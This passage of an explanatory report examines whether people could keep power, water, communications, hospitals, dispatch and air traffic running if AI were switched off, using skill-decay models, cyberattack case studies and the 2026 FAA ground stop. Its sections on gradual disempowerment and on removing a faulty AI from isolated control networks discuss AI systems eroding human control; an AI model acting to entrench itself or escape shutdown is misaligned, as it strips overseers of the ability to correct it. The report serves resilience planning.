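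Some of the missing knowledge is about how to work as a team. A benefits office might have ten clerks who could each still assess a claim but have never had to divide the work among themselves or check one another's decisions. Testing each clerk individually would not reveal this problem. Written procedures like those in Trygar's account of the Town of X-Ray can preserve some of this knowledge, but they rarely cover details such as whose judgement to trust when two files conflict.

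An institution can keep its people but lose the tools and records they need. Bainbridge pointed out that operators used to computer displays may be in trouble if they lose them in an emergency, and thought it sensible to wire the main instruments directly. Shelby's payments firm would face a similar loss if it had scrapped its old rules for flagging transactions. Records that survive can also be wrong. Frimpong warns that organisations store an AI's classifications in their databases as if they were facts. If an office switches off an AI because its risk scores were wrong, the clerks may be left with thousands of files that still contain those scores, and would need the original documents to start again.

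Recruitment fails more slowly and probably takes longer to repair. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the work. The supply of trained people can therefore shrink before the AI is good enough to replace them.

The loss of skills could start with entry-level work. In Scientific American, Rinta-Kahila expects AI to take over basic tasks that people used to do early in their careers, and warns that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well. The same may happen in accounting and law. If this forecast is right, the effect on a backup would appear years later, when the juniors who never learned the work would have become its experienced staff.

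### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues' model, published in March 2026, describes how these losses might feed on themselves. It has two variables. H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. A third quantity, K, is the AI's capability on the same scale, and stays fixed. Capability changes as follows:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

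The first part is learning. People learn at a rate α, but only on the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already know something. The small number ε lets a complete beginner start learning. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with delegation. With Park and colleagues' baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01), someone at 80% of full competence can stay there only by delegating no more than about a quarter of their tasks.

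Delegation changes too:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

People delegate more to AI when it is better than they are and when other people delegate, which creates social pressure to do the same. As their own skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, so they delegate more and lose more skill. The "paradox" in the paper's title is that improving the AI can make the combined human and AI system less stable.

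Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. When AI capability (K) was below 0.80, average human capability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where human capability falls most steeply. They estimate that GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in 2023 on a set of professional and academic tests, but caution that such tests may overstate how well an AI does real work.

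No one has observed this threshold. It follows from the form of the equations and the simulation's settings, and it ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 depending on those settings. Without random variation, full competence is stable at any K below 1. In the simulation, the sharp drop appears at a lower K because chance pushes some people into the cycle of delegating and forgetting. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold.

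Even the decay rates are poorly supported. Park and colleagues calculated the medical rate by treating the result of the Polish colonoscopy study as a 21% loss of capability in 12 weeks. The Norwegian trial would give a rate close to zero. For pilots, they took a 38% failure rate to mean that average capability had fallen by 38% over 20 years, which makes sense only if nearly all the pilots would have passed at the start of that period. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit is good, but many other things changed in schools over those two decades, and Park and colleagues concede that the fit can't establish a cause.

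The most quoted result concerns compulsory practice. With K at 0.90, Park and colleagues required people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Final human capability (1 = full competence) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In the model, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises their remaining capability from 0.159 to 0.305, which is 92% more but still less than a third of full competence. They need to do 40% of tasks without AI to pass 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient. Even with no requirement, people get some practice because the simulated AI fails 5% of the time. The benefit of practice is an assumption of the model, though a very reasonable one. Its size depends on the chosen rates, so a utility shouldn't adopt 20% as a target on this basis.

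The claim that dependency is irreversible looks weaker still. Park and colleagues say that people who start with no capability would need about 2,000 time steps to regain half of it after the AI is gone. That figure is based on their very slow initial pace, but in the model learning speeds up as people improve. Solving the equation with the same values gives about 92 steps, and Park and colleagues' own sensitivity test gives 78. Ninety-two steps is less than two years if each step is a week, and nearly eight years if each is a month. In the model, people are trapped mainly while the AI remains available and they keep delegating to it.

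Either period would be much too long for someone who has to take over a service immediately. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the more modest claim that people who rely heavily on AI face a "re-entry barrier", becoming reluctant to work without it and less confident in their own judgement. They can recover, but "recovery requires time that the moment of re-entry does not grant". This idea is more useful for human backups and doesn't depend on a threshold.

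### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry from particular skills to whole societies. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees this. How well these systems do so is open to doubt, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention genocide and the loss of basic rights, but their argument only requires that people still benefit enough from these systems to have something to lose.

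People keep institutions on their side by voting and choosing what to buy, and by doing the work that institutions depend on. A government funded by workers' taxes, for instance, has a reason to look after workers. It's hard to know how much protection people get from being needed for their work. Pensioners do little paid work, but many governments still support them because of votes and laws. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those laws developed in states that needed workers, and that nobody has yet seen a state that doesn't need them.

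If AI replaces human work and thought, they argue, both kinds of influence weaken. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object that delegation alone doesn't show that people have lost control. People may still have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A working human-operated backup could be that replacement.

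Kulveit and colleagues add that societies already reward some things that harm people, and that AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. AI might also help regulators stop the harm, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger. They also argue that problems in one system spread to others. For instance, companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Influence can also run the other way, when voters get a government to restrain companies, but only if voters still have some power.

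Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if these systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that calling the loss permanent requires separate evidence that no realistic way back remains. Kulveit and colleagues offer plausible mechanisms but don't measure how far any of them has gone.

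Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to those that hand more control to AI. This argument is useful even to readers who reject their catastrophic conclusion. Companies face similar pressure to cut standby staff, who must be paid every year but are needed only in an outage. A manager can save money by cutting them, but if every manager does so, a whole sector may lose its backup.

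### Is there a point of no return?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a reversibility threshold for institutions. Each crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, and some of them leave. Once an institution's capacity falls below the threshold, it could still rebuild in theory, but only by taking money from current emergencies and from AI that does the job more efficiently. Sahoo expects that no institution would choose to do this. In simulations of an imagined government that relies on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual job), institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. These figures don't come from data on real institutions.

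The argument also depends on the AI remaining available. If a government has switched it off as unsafe, the cheaper alternative is gone and rebuilding becomes much easier to justify. The main concern is then whether the public can bear the disruption until rebuilding is finished, which depends heavily on how many experienced people are left. Suppose an agency needs 250 caseworkers, and each experienced one can train four newcomers in six months, who can then do the same. Ten experts would grow to 50 after six months and 250 after a year. Two experts would need 18 months. With none, the agency would have to work out the job again from its old files, if it still had them.

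## Could people keep electricity, water and communications running?

People could probably keep most towns' water flowing for days without AI. They could run a power grid at reduced quality if its fast automatic equipment still worked, but they could take over very little of what a modern telephone or internet network does. The best evidence comes from several cyberattacks and one very large blackout, none of which was an AI failure. In the cyberattacks, staff lost older control systems that an AI would normally use to operate the equipment, so these cases mainly show how people cope without automation.

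### What would still work without the AI

On power grids in 2026, AI mostly helps with planning and monitoring. Grid companies use it to forecast demand and wind and solar output, to advise dispatchers on which power stations to run, and to find equipment that is about to fail. Telecom companies use it to detect faults and tune mobile networks, for example by adjusting antennas or switching off spare capacity at night. AI's role in these systems may grow. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Strategic Plan 2026-2030* includes work on securing AI systems "used to operate, control, or defend" the country's energy systems. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to train AI agents that defend waterworks against hackers in real time.

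Older automation handles the fast tasks and can run without AI. Protective relays open circuit breakers when the current becomes dangerous, and governors adjust turbines as the grid's frequency changes. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers start pumps and dose chemicals. Routers choose paths for data by fixed rules.

If a grid company loses only its AI, a dispatcher can estimate tomorrow's demand from the same day last week and keep more power in reserve in case the estimate is wrong. Suppose demand is 10,000 megawatts and the usual forecast error rises from 2% to 5%. Covering that error takes 500 megawatts of reserve instead of 200, which costs more but avoids outages. The problem is much more serious if the AI could also send commands to the older controls, because staff may have to disconnect those controls until someone has checked them.

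### Why balancing a grid has to stay automatic

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so when a power station fails, the spinning machines in the other stations have to make up the difference for a moment. They slow down as they do, and the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, falls at an initial rate of

df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2H)

where f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the lost power as a share of the grid's generating capacity. H is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply that full capacity from their stored motion alone. If H is 4 seconds and the grid loses 5% of its capacity, the frequency falls by about 0.3 hertz a second. Continental European grids start cutting off customers automatically at 49 hertz, which they would reach in just over three seconds if nothing else responded. Nobody can read an alarm, work out what it means and act on it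 in that time.

People could do only the slower jobs, such as scheduling power stations for the next day and opening and closing breakers. The 2015 attack in Ukraine is the best-documented test of operating breakers by hand.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distribution company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open substation breakers. The attackers also struck two other companies at about the same time. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), they opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They also overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers from their control rooms. The companies sent engineers to operate the substations by hand and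 restored power in six hours.

The outage was shorter in some places. It lasted three hours at 30 substations belonging to one company, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC.

Restoring normal control took far longer. Idaho National Laboratory found that more than two months later, the companies were still running the substations manually because they couldn't operate the breakers remotely. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take 210 people working 40 hours a week. Roving crews need fewer people but take longer to reach a fault. SANS and E-ISAC therefore advise companies to work out how many spare control devices they would need after such an attack.

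This is strong evidence that people can restore power by hand, but the conditions were fairly favorable. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the attack reached only a small share of the country's customers. The rest of the grid was still running, so crews had a live supply to reconnect to, and automatic equipment kept the grid in balance. The companies also had engineers who could operate a substation on site. A company that had let AI plan its switching for ten years might have fewer such engineers.

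### Restarting a dead grid

At 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. The voltage had risen too high, and generators disconnected to prevent damage. This pushed the voltage up further and caused more generators to disconnect. Engineers then had to restart almost the whole system.

Most power stations can't start by themselves, because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity from the grid. Restarting a dead grid, called a black start, therefore begins with the few that can. A hydroelectric station, for instance, may need only a battery or a small diesel generator to open its gates. Staff first open breakers to split the network into pieces. They use a self-starting station to energise a line to a larger one, then connect customers in small blocks so that demand never exceeds what the running stations can supply. The demand from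 each block can be hard to predict, because after a long outage every fridge and heater in a district may switch on at once. This process creates several small working grids, called "islands". Before joining two islands, operators have to match their frequency, voltage and wave timing, because a mismatch could damage equipment.

Spain also got help from its neighbours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives this timeline in Spanish time:

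| Time | Step | Time since the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | First line from France is live again | 11 minutes |
| 13:04 | Link from Morocco is live again | About half an hour |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal is live again | 6 hours |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is restored | Nearly 12 hours |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is restored | About 15½ hours |

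Portugal also restarted two of its own power stations, but only after failed attempts.

None of these steps requires AI, and reliability rules in many countries already require grid companies to plan for them. But the steps do depend on communications. Control room staff have to know which breakers are open and reach people at power stations and substations, while the backup batteries at those sites and at mobile phone masts run down. The Spanish and Portuguese operators still had their control systems. If they had lost them, as the Ukrainian companies did, crews would have had to drive to substations for many of the steps, and the restart could easily have taken days.

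### Grids with many small generators

A thousand-megawatt power station has one control room, which a dispatcher can reach with one phone call. If 5-megawatt solar plants replaced it, dispatchers would need to make 200 calls. At three minutes each, the calls would take one person ten hours, or 20 people half an hour, and by then moving clouds may have changed the plants' output. There are too many rooftop panels to control by phone. A dispatcher can disconnect a whole district to cut off its panels, but the people who live there would also lose power from the grid.

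Solar panels and batteries have no heavy spinning parts, so the grid's frequency can fall faster when something fails. If H in the earlier example drops from 4 seconds to 2, the frequency falls to 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds. Batteries can respond quickly enough to prevent this, but only under automatic control.

People could probably still run such a grid, but crudely. They could give small generators fixed limits in advance, keep some large stations running to absorb changes in supply and demand, and ration power by district. Hydropower is especially useful because operators can turn it up and down quickly. Semafor's *Ukraine's grid confronts the possibility of total collapse* reports that Ukraine has lost most of its hydroelectric dams to destruction or occupation and, according to a grid official, can now balance supply and demand only by cutting demand. A country that kept no flexible power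 stations for emergencies would have the same problem if its AI stopped coordinating batteries and small generators.

### Running a waterworks by hand

Pumping is the easiest part of the job if the plant has the hand switches and simple gauges that Trygar recommends.

Chemical dosing has to match the flow of water. A plant that treats 100 cubic metres of water an hour with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre needs 200 grams of chlorine an hour. If its chlorine solution contains 125 grams per litre, that means 1.6 litres of solution an hour, or about 27 millilitres a minute, which an operator can check with a measuring cylinder and a stopwatch. If someone starts a second pump and doubles the flow without changing the dosing rate, the water gets only half the chlorine it needs. Staff therefore have to test the water regularly with hand-held meters for chlorine, acidity and cloudiness. Laboratory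 tests for bacteria take about a day, so they can confirm that the water was safe but are too slow to guide the dosing.

The work grows quickly when a utility has many sites. Suppose a utility has 12 wells, tanks and pumping stations, each needing a 20-minute visit and a 15-minute drive. One person would take seven hours to visit them all. Visiting every site once every four hours would take two people on duty at all times, which means at least nine staff on 40-hour weeks, without counting cover for illness or holidays. Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators in total, according to McLaughlin. Two people could keep up manual rounds through a bad night but not for a month.

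The cyberattacks on US water utilities in July 2026 tested manual operation at many utilities at once. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports attacks in at least 12 states and cites CISA's judgement that none caused significant disruption. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* says manual control kept most of the affected utilities running. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that crews in Plymouth, Minnesota, a city of about 80,000, kept the system going with no effect on water levels or quality.

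The attacks caused some real problems that the phrase "no significant disruption" leaves out. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects, and warns that low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Electrical Contractor's *Hackers Target Water Infrastructure* quotes an earlier CISA statement that the attacks led to boil-water notices in Georgia. The severity of the effects depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, which the FBI and EPA now advise utilities to practise.

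Some utilities ran by hand for much longer than the few hours that Braham, Minnesota, needed. In Minot, North Dakota, staff ran the water plant manually for about 16 hours after an attack in March, according to DysruptionHub's *Minot water plant ransomware incident forces manual operations in North Dakota* (2026). In July, staff in Childersburg, Alabama, switched off their control system after an attack on one controller. They left it off while specialists made security improvements expected to take about two weeks, according to Antipov's Russian news report *Американские водоканалы успешно отбили атаку, просто вернувшись к технологиям прошлого века* (2026). In Woodbine, New Jersey, attackers broke the telephone link to the water system, and staff restarted the equipment by hand.

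| Place | What staff lost | Time until normal control returned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham, July 2026 | Pump and plant controls | A couple of hours to restore the flow by hand | McLaughlin |
| Minot, March 2026 | A server at the treatment plant | About 16 hours | DysruptionHub |
| Woodbine, July 2026 | The telephone link to the water system | Two days at most | Antipov |
| Childersburg, July 2026 | The whole control system, which staff switched off | About two weeks planned | Antipov |
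| Ukraine's power distributors, December 2015 | Remote control of substations | More than two months | Idaho National Laboratory |

The water cases are encouraging, but the July attackers mostly changed passwords and network addresses, which locked staff out without damaging pumps. The utilities also still had people who knew the plants. After years of AI operation, a disruption might damage the pumps, and the utilities might no longer have people who know the plants.

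### Communications are the hardest to replace

A large internet router forwards many millions of packets of data a second, looking up each one's destination in a table. When a cable breaks, routers exchange messages and update their tables within seconds. People write the rules for this process but can't do the work themselves. At most, engineers could set a few important routes by hand, for example between a grid control room and its main power stations.

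People couldn't handle even ordinary phone calls by hand. If a switchboard operator could connect one call every 30 seconds, a town that makes 10,000 calls an hour would need 84 operators working at once, and switchboards that phone companies scrapped decades ago.

Routers should keep working without the AI. A mobile network can run on fixed settings while engineers handle the worst faults, though it would be more congested and use more energy. The engineers would need a saved copy of settings known to work, because an AI that had been getting worse for weeks might have left bad ones in place.

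If the communications network fails, people need other ways to talk. Repair crews can use two-way radios, which work without a phone company. Some power companies have their own fixed lines, and satellite phones can reach remote sites as long as the satellite company's systems work. Old copper telephone lines get their power from the exchange, so they can work in a house without electricity, but many countries are removing them. Radio stations with generators can still inform the public.

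These replacements carry very little traffic. A shared radio channel usually allows one conversation at a time. If a dispatcher needs a minute to give a switching instruction and hear it repeated back, one channel allows 60 instructions an hour for the whole region. Attackers may also target the backup. Idaho National Laboratory reports that attackers in Ukraine flooded one company's call centre with calls and cut the backup power to phone systems.

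### Running in isolation for weeks or months

In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to help vital services keep running while cut off from outside networks. CISA tells operators to assume that the internet, phone networks and suppliers are unreliable and that attackers are already inside some of their control systems. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches 'CI Fortify' to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*, the aim is to deliver essential services under these conditions for weeks or months. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's summary, adds that remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools may be unavailable. Although CI Fortify is a plan for cyberattacks, an operator that followed it would also be better prepared to lose an AI that runs in someone else's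 data centre.

A joint guide followed in July, led by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). It has six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service.
2. Identify the customers who need it most, such as hospitals or military bases, and set a target for them in megawatts or gallons a day.
3. Group systems by how critical and how trustworthy they are.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems and mark where staff could cut it.
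5. Build the separation, ideally with no shared equipment between vital and other networks.
6. Write a plan for disconnecting, and test it.

From the second step, the operator learns how much manual capacity it needs. Problems are most likely to surface in the sixth step, because control systems often rely on something in the office network, such as its clock or login server. The guide recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only some may miss such links.

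Operators can disconnect in stages as the threat grows. The guide gives an example for an imaginary electricity transmission company. The last column of the table illustrates what each stage could mean for an AI.

| Stage | What the company cuts off | Possible effect on an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to control systems for staff working remotely | Specialists can't adjust it from home |
| 2 | Remote access from within the company's own premises | Staff have to go to the control equipment |
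| 3 | All links between control systems and other networks | An AI in the cloud or office network can't receive data or send schedules |
| 4 | Less important links to other control systems | Its forecasts lose some of their data |
| 5 | Everything outside the vital control systems | Only an AI installed inside them still works |

The last stage matters for a safety shutdown because a faulty AI running inside the isolated network stays connected to the breakers or pumps even after the network is disconnected from the outside. Staff therefore need a separate way to remove it.

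The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that isolating systems has drawbacks. Building the separation takes time and money. Disconnecting interrupts data exchange with other utilities and forces staff to do more by hand. Isolated systems miss security updates and can't be monitored from outside. Staff have to carry files on memory sticks, which may bring in a virus. In a widespread crisis, operators would also compete for the same fuel, chemicals and repair specialists.

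A service spread over many sites may not be able to isolate itself fully, because its control signals often have to travel over a phone company's network. The guide suggests encrypting these signals and having an emergency plan in case the link is lost. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), from the water sector's information-sharing centre, WaterISAC, says that complete isolation at every site is not feasible for many utilities. Such a utility either keeps some outside links or sends people to its sites, and few small towns have enough people to staff their sites for months.

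Isolation can also come too late. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, an executive at the security company Xage says attackers often get in well before anyone starts responding to a crisis. CI Fortify's other goal is therefore recovery, which includes rehearsing how to replace damaged parts and switch to manual operation.

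### Controls with no computer in them

Ukraine's quick recovery led US senators to ask whether the American grid should have some deliberately old-fashioned controls. Neither an attacker nor a faulty AI can reach a hand-operated switch over the internet. Congress set up a two-year pilot through the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, part of the defence bill for 2020. Utility Dive reported in 2019 that the pilot would research and test solutions including "analog and nondigital control systems". An earlier Senate version offered $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group, according to PubKGroup.

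The programme's best-known results are about digital security. Industrial Cyber's *DOE highlights work carried out by SEI ETF* lists 20 new categories of weakness in control systems, model designs for energy networks and a guide to existing standards. The programme also led to a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which the U.S. Department of Energy describes as building protection against cyberattacks into equipment from the design stage. Such protection could include a mechanical limit or a manual switch, but this aim is much broader than the one that inspired the senators. The results also don't establish how well non-digital controls would work across a modern grid or what they would cost.

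Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he likes technology but has kept internet-connected controls out of his wastewater system because securing them would take too much time, money and expertise. A small plant can run without them if someone is willing to visit it. A national grid needs automatic balancing, but it could keep hand-operated breakers at the substations that supply hospitals and waterworks, and at the power stations it would need for a black start.

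## Could people keep hospitals, emergency services and transport running?

Hospitals and ambulance dispatchers could keep working without AI, though patients would wait longer and some would probably die as a result. The backup for air traffic control is instead to stop takeoffs and help aircraft already flying to land. Most of the evidence comes from cyberattacks and network faults, and only the driverless-car cases involve the loss of a service that AI was running.

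### What a hospital loses with its AI

Hospitals in 2026 mostly use AI to assist staff. Some programs flag scans that show suspected strokes and move them up the radiologist's queue. Others help with triage, warn that a patient is getting worse, or draft notes from a recorded conversation. If these tools stop but other systems keep working, doctors can still read scans and write notes, but they may not get to the most urgent cases first. If 30 brain scans are waiting and one radiologist needs ten minutes for each, the last patient waits nearly five hours unless someone phones to say that the scan is urgent.

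Nurses already have a good substitute for the warning models. Britain's Royal College of Physicians publishes a scoring system called NEWS2, which gives a patient 0 to 3 points each for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature, plus 2 points for anyone receiving extra oxygen. A total of 7 or more should trigger an emergency response. A nurse can work out the score with a pen. Ordinary bedside alarms don't need AI either, because they go off at fixed limits.

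Losing the electronic patient record, which holds prescriptions, allergies and test results, is much worse. An AI failure could also cause this if the AI had been writing to the record and staff no longer trusted its entries.

### Working on paper

Hospitals call a period without their computer systems "downtime" and usually have a procedure for it. Staff print current drug lists and allergies from a standby computer that stores a recent copy of the records. Doctors write orders on paper forms, and runners carry the forms and blood samples to the laboratory. The laboratory's machines can often still analyse blood, but the results no longer appear on the ward's screens. Laboratory staff phone the ward with dangerous results, and the person who answers reads each one back to catch mistakes. Runners bring the other results on paper.

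Phoning every result would take too long. If a laboratory produces 2,000 results a day and each call takes two minutes, the calls would take 67 hours, enough to occupy three people around the clock, and someone on the ward would have to answer each one.

When the computers return, staff still have to enter the paper records. If a hospital has 400 patients and each patient's records take half an hour to type up per day of downtime, a two-week downtime leaves 2,800 hours of data entry, or 70 working weeks for one person. Until staff finish, a doctor may have to check both the paper and the computer records for a patient's history.

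Having a procedure doesn't guarantee that staff will use it. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched about 80,000 reports of safety problems at US hospitals and found 76 that involved downtime. Nearly half of these concerned laboratory orders and results. In 46% of the 76 reports, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or had none to follow. Staff file these reports when something goes wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often downtime goes well. Skill decay could make this worse, since a nurse who trained on electronic records may never have filled in a paper drug chart.

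### What happens to patients

The best estimate of deaths from ransomware attacks on US hospitals comes from McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), who matched attacks with records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Many ambulances went elsewhere, so the patients who arrived during an attack may have differed from the usual ones. The researchers therefore looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. Normally about 3 in 100 of them would have died there, but during an attack about 4 in 100 did. The researchers estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

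That is a large effect, but the estimate depends on a fairly small number of attacks and on how well the comparison patients match. It also includes the effects of losing everything the attackers disabled, which may include phones and scanners as well as records.

Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no such rise in deaths after the WannaCry attack hit England's National Health Service (NHS) in May 2017, although infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. The disruption lasted about a week, and deaths are a crude measure that can miss other harm. The two results could both be right, because hospitals differed in how many systems they lost and for how long.

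Patients at neighbouring hospitals can suffer too. In May 2021, ransomware disabled a group of hospitals in San Diego for about a month. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that still had all their computers:

| Measure at the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | First four weeks of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
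| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patients who left without seeing a doctor | 158 | 360 |
| Median stay for patients later admitted | 10.2 hours | 13.7 hours |

This was a before-and-after comparison in one city, so some of the change may have had other causes. Still, a hospital that plans to divert its ambulances relies on its neighbours' spare capacity, so diversion would not help if every hospital in the region lost the same system.

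On June 3, 2024, ransomware disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several London hospitals and family doctors. The hospitals still had their staff and wards, but they couldn't get enough blood tests. They also couldn't match donated blood to patients at the usual speed, so the NHS appealed for donors with type O blood, which is the safest to give without matching. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England. In 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death.

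None of these attacks involved AI, but a single AI supplier could be in the same position as Synnovis, with many hospitals depending on it and none able to replace it alone.

### Taking emergency calls on cards

Ambulance dispatch began on paper, and many call centres still keep a set of cards. A call-taker asks for the address and the problem, then turns to the matching card, such as the one for chest pain. The card lists the questions to ask, how urgent each answer makes the call, and what the caller should do until help comes. The call-taker writes the details on a second card and passes it to a dispatcher, who chooses an ambulance, radios the crew and keeps the card in that ambulance's slot until the crew is free.

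London's ambulance service handled emergency calls on paper until 1992, when it brought in a computer system. The official inquiry into the system's failure reported 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day. The system broke down under load that October, and staff went partly back to paper. After it crashed completely on November 4, they used paper for everything. The system was ordinary software rather than AI, and staff had used the manual method only weeks before. The service now takes several times as many calls, and few of its staff can remember working on paper.

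The radio is likely to limit a manual system before the telephone does. Suppose each job needs two minutes of radio time for the dispatcher to send the crew and for the crew to report its progress. One channel can then carry at most 30 jobs an hour. Calls arrive at random, so queues form well below that limit. If λ is the number of jobs an hour and μ is the maximum, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

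W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

hours. At 15 jobs an hour the wait is two minutes, but at 24 it is eight, which is far too long for someone whose heart has stopped. At 15 jobs per channel, London's 1992 load would need five channels with a dispatcher on each.

Losing only the AI would matter much less, at least today. Blomberg and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial in Copenhagen of a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to a likely cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cases with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Losing the AI would matter more if a centre let it answer most calls and employed fewer call-takers as a result.

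### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, November 13, 2026, US air traffic controllers began losing radar pictures and radio contact. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted nearly all departures. Traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026).

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress the agency's fullest explanation on December 1. The trouble began at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician from the contractor L3Harris failed to install a new router on October 21 and returned on November 13 to try again. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that a fault in the main fibre-optic line, which the technician didn't know about, kept the router from being configured properly. The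 technician forced the change through anyway. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread across the FAA's network at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

The flood of network traffic overloaded older equipment. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that radar and communications were intermittent at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, at times on both their primary and backup lines. The same fault could therefore reach the backups. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where another newly installed router had malfunctioned.

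L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, but the equipment's maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, says its device worked as configured, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. Nobody has linked the failure to AI, and the FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. In *Six days, six outages*, Kerravala (2026) sees no connection between the failure and a large Microsoft outage the day before.

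About 3,100 aircraft bound for US airports were in the air when the FAA's ground stop began, according to flight-tracking data in KIRO 7's *How can the FAA still communicate with planes during a ground stop?* (2026). Controllers could try to reach them by voice radio, text message or emergency frequency. Scribner (2026) writes in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* that switching to a backup radio seldom takes more than a minute in a typical outage. He
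 also cites reports that about 3,500 aircraft landed safely, a figure that may be higher because it includes flights bound elsewhere.

Pilots who lose radio contact also have rules to follow. They set the aircraft's transponder to a code that means "radio failure". In clear weather they land at a suitable airport, and otherwise they keep to the route and altitudes the rules prescribe. Controllers can then predict where the aircraft will go and keep others out of its way.

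The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them. Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*, reports that more than 10,000 flights were delayed that day. The Straits Times reports that the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days. The counts overlap because airlines delay some flights before cancelling them. Scribner reports that delays and cancellations continued after the network had recovered because airlines had to move crews and aircraft back into position.

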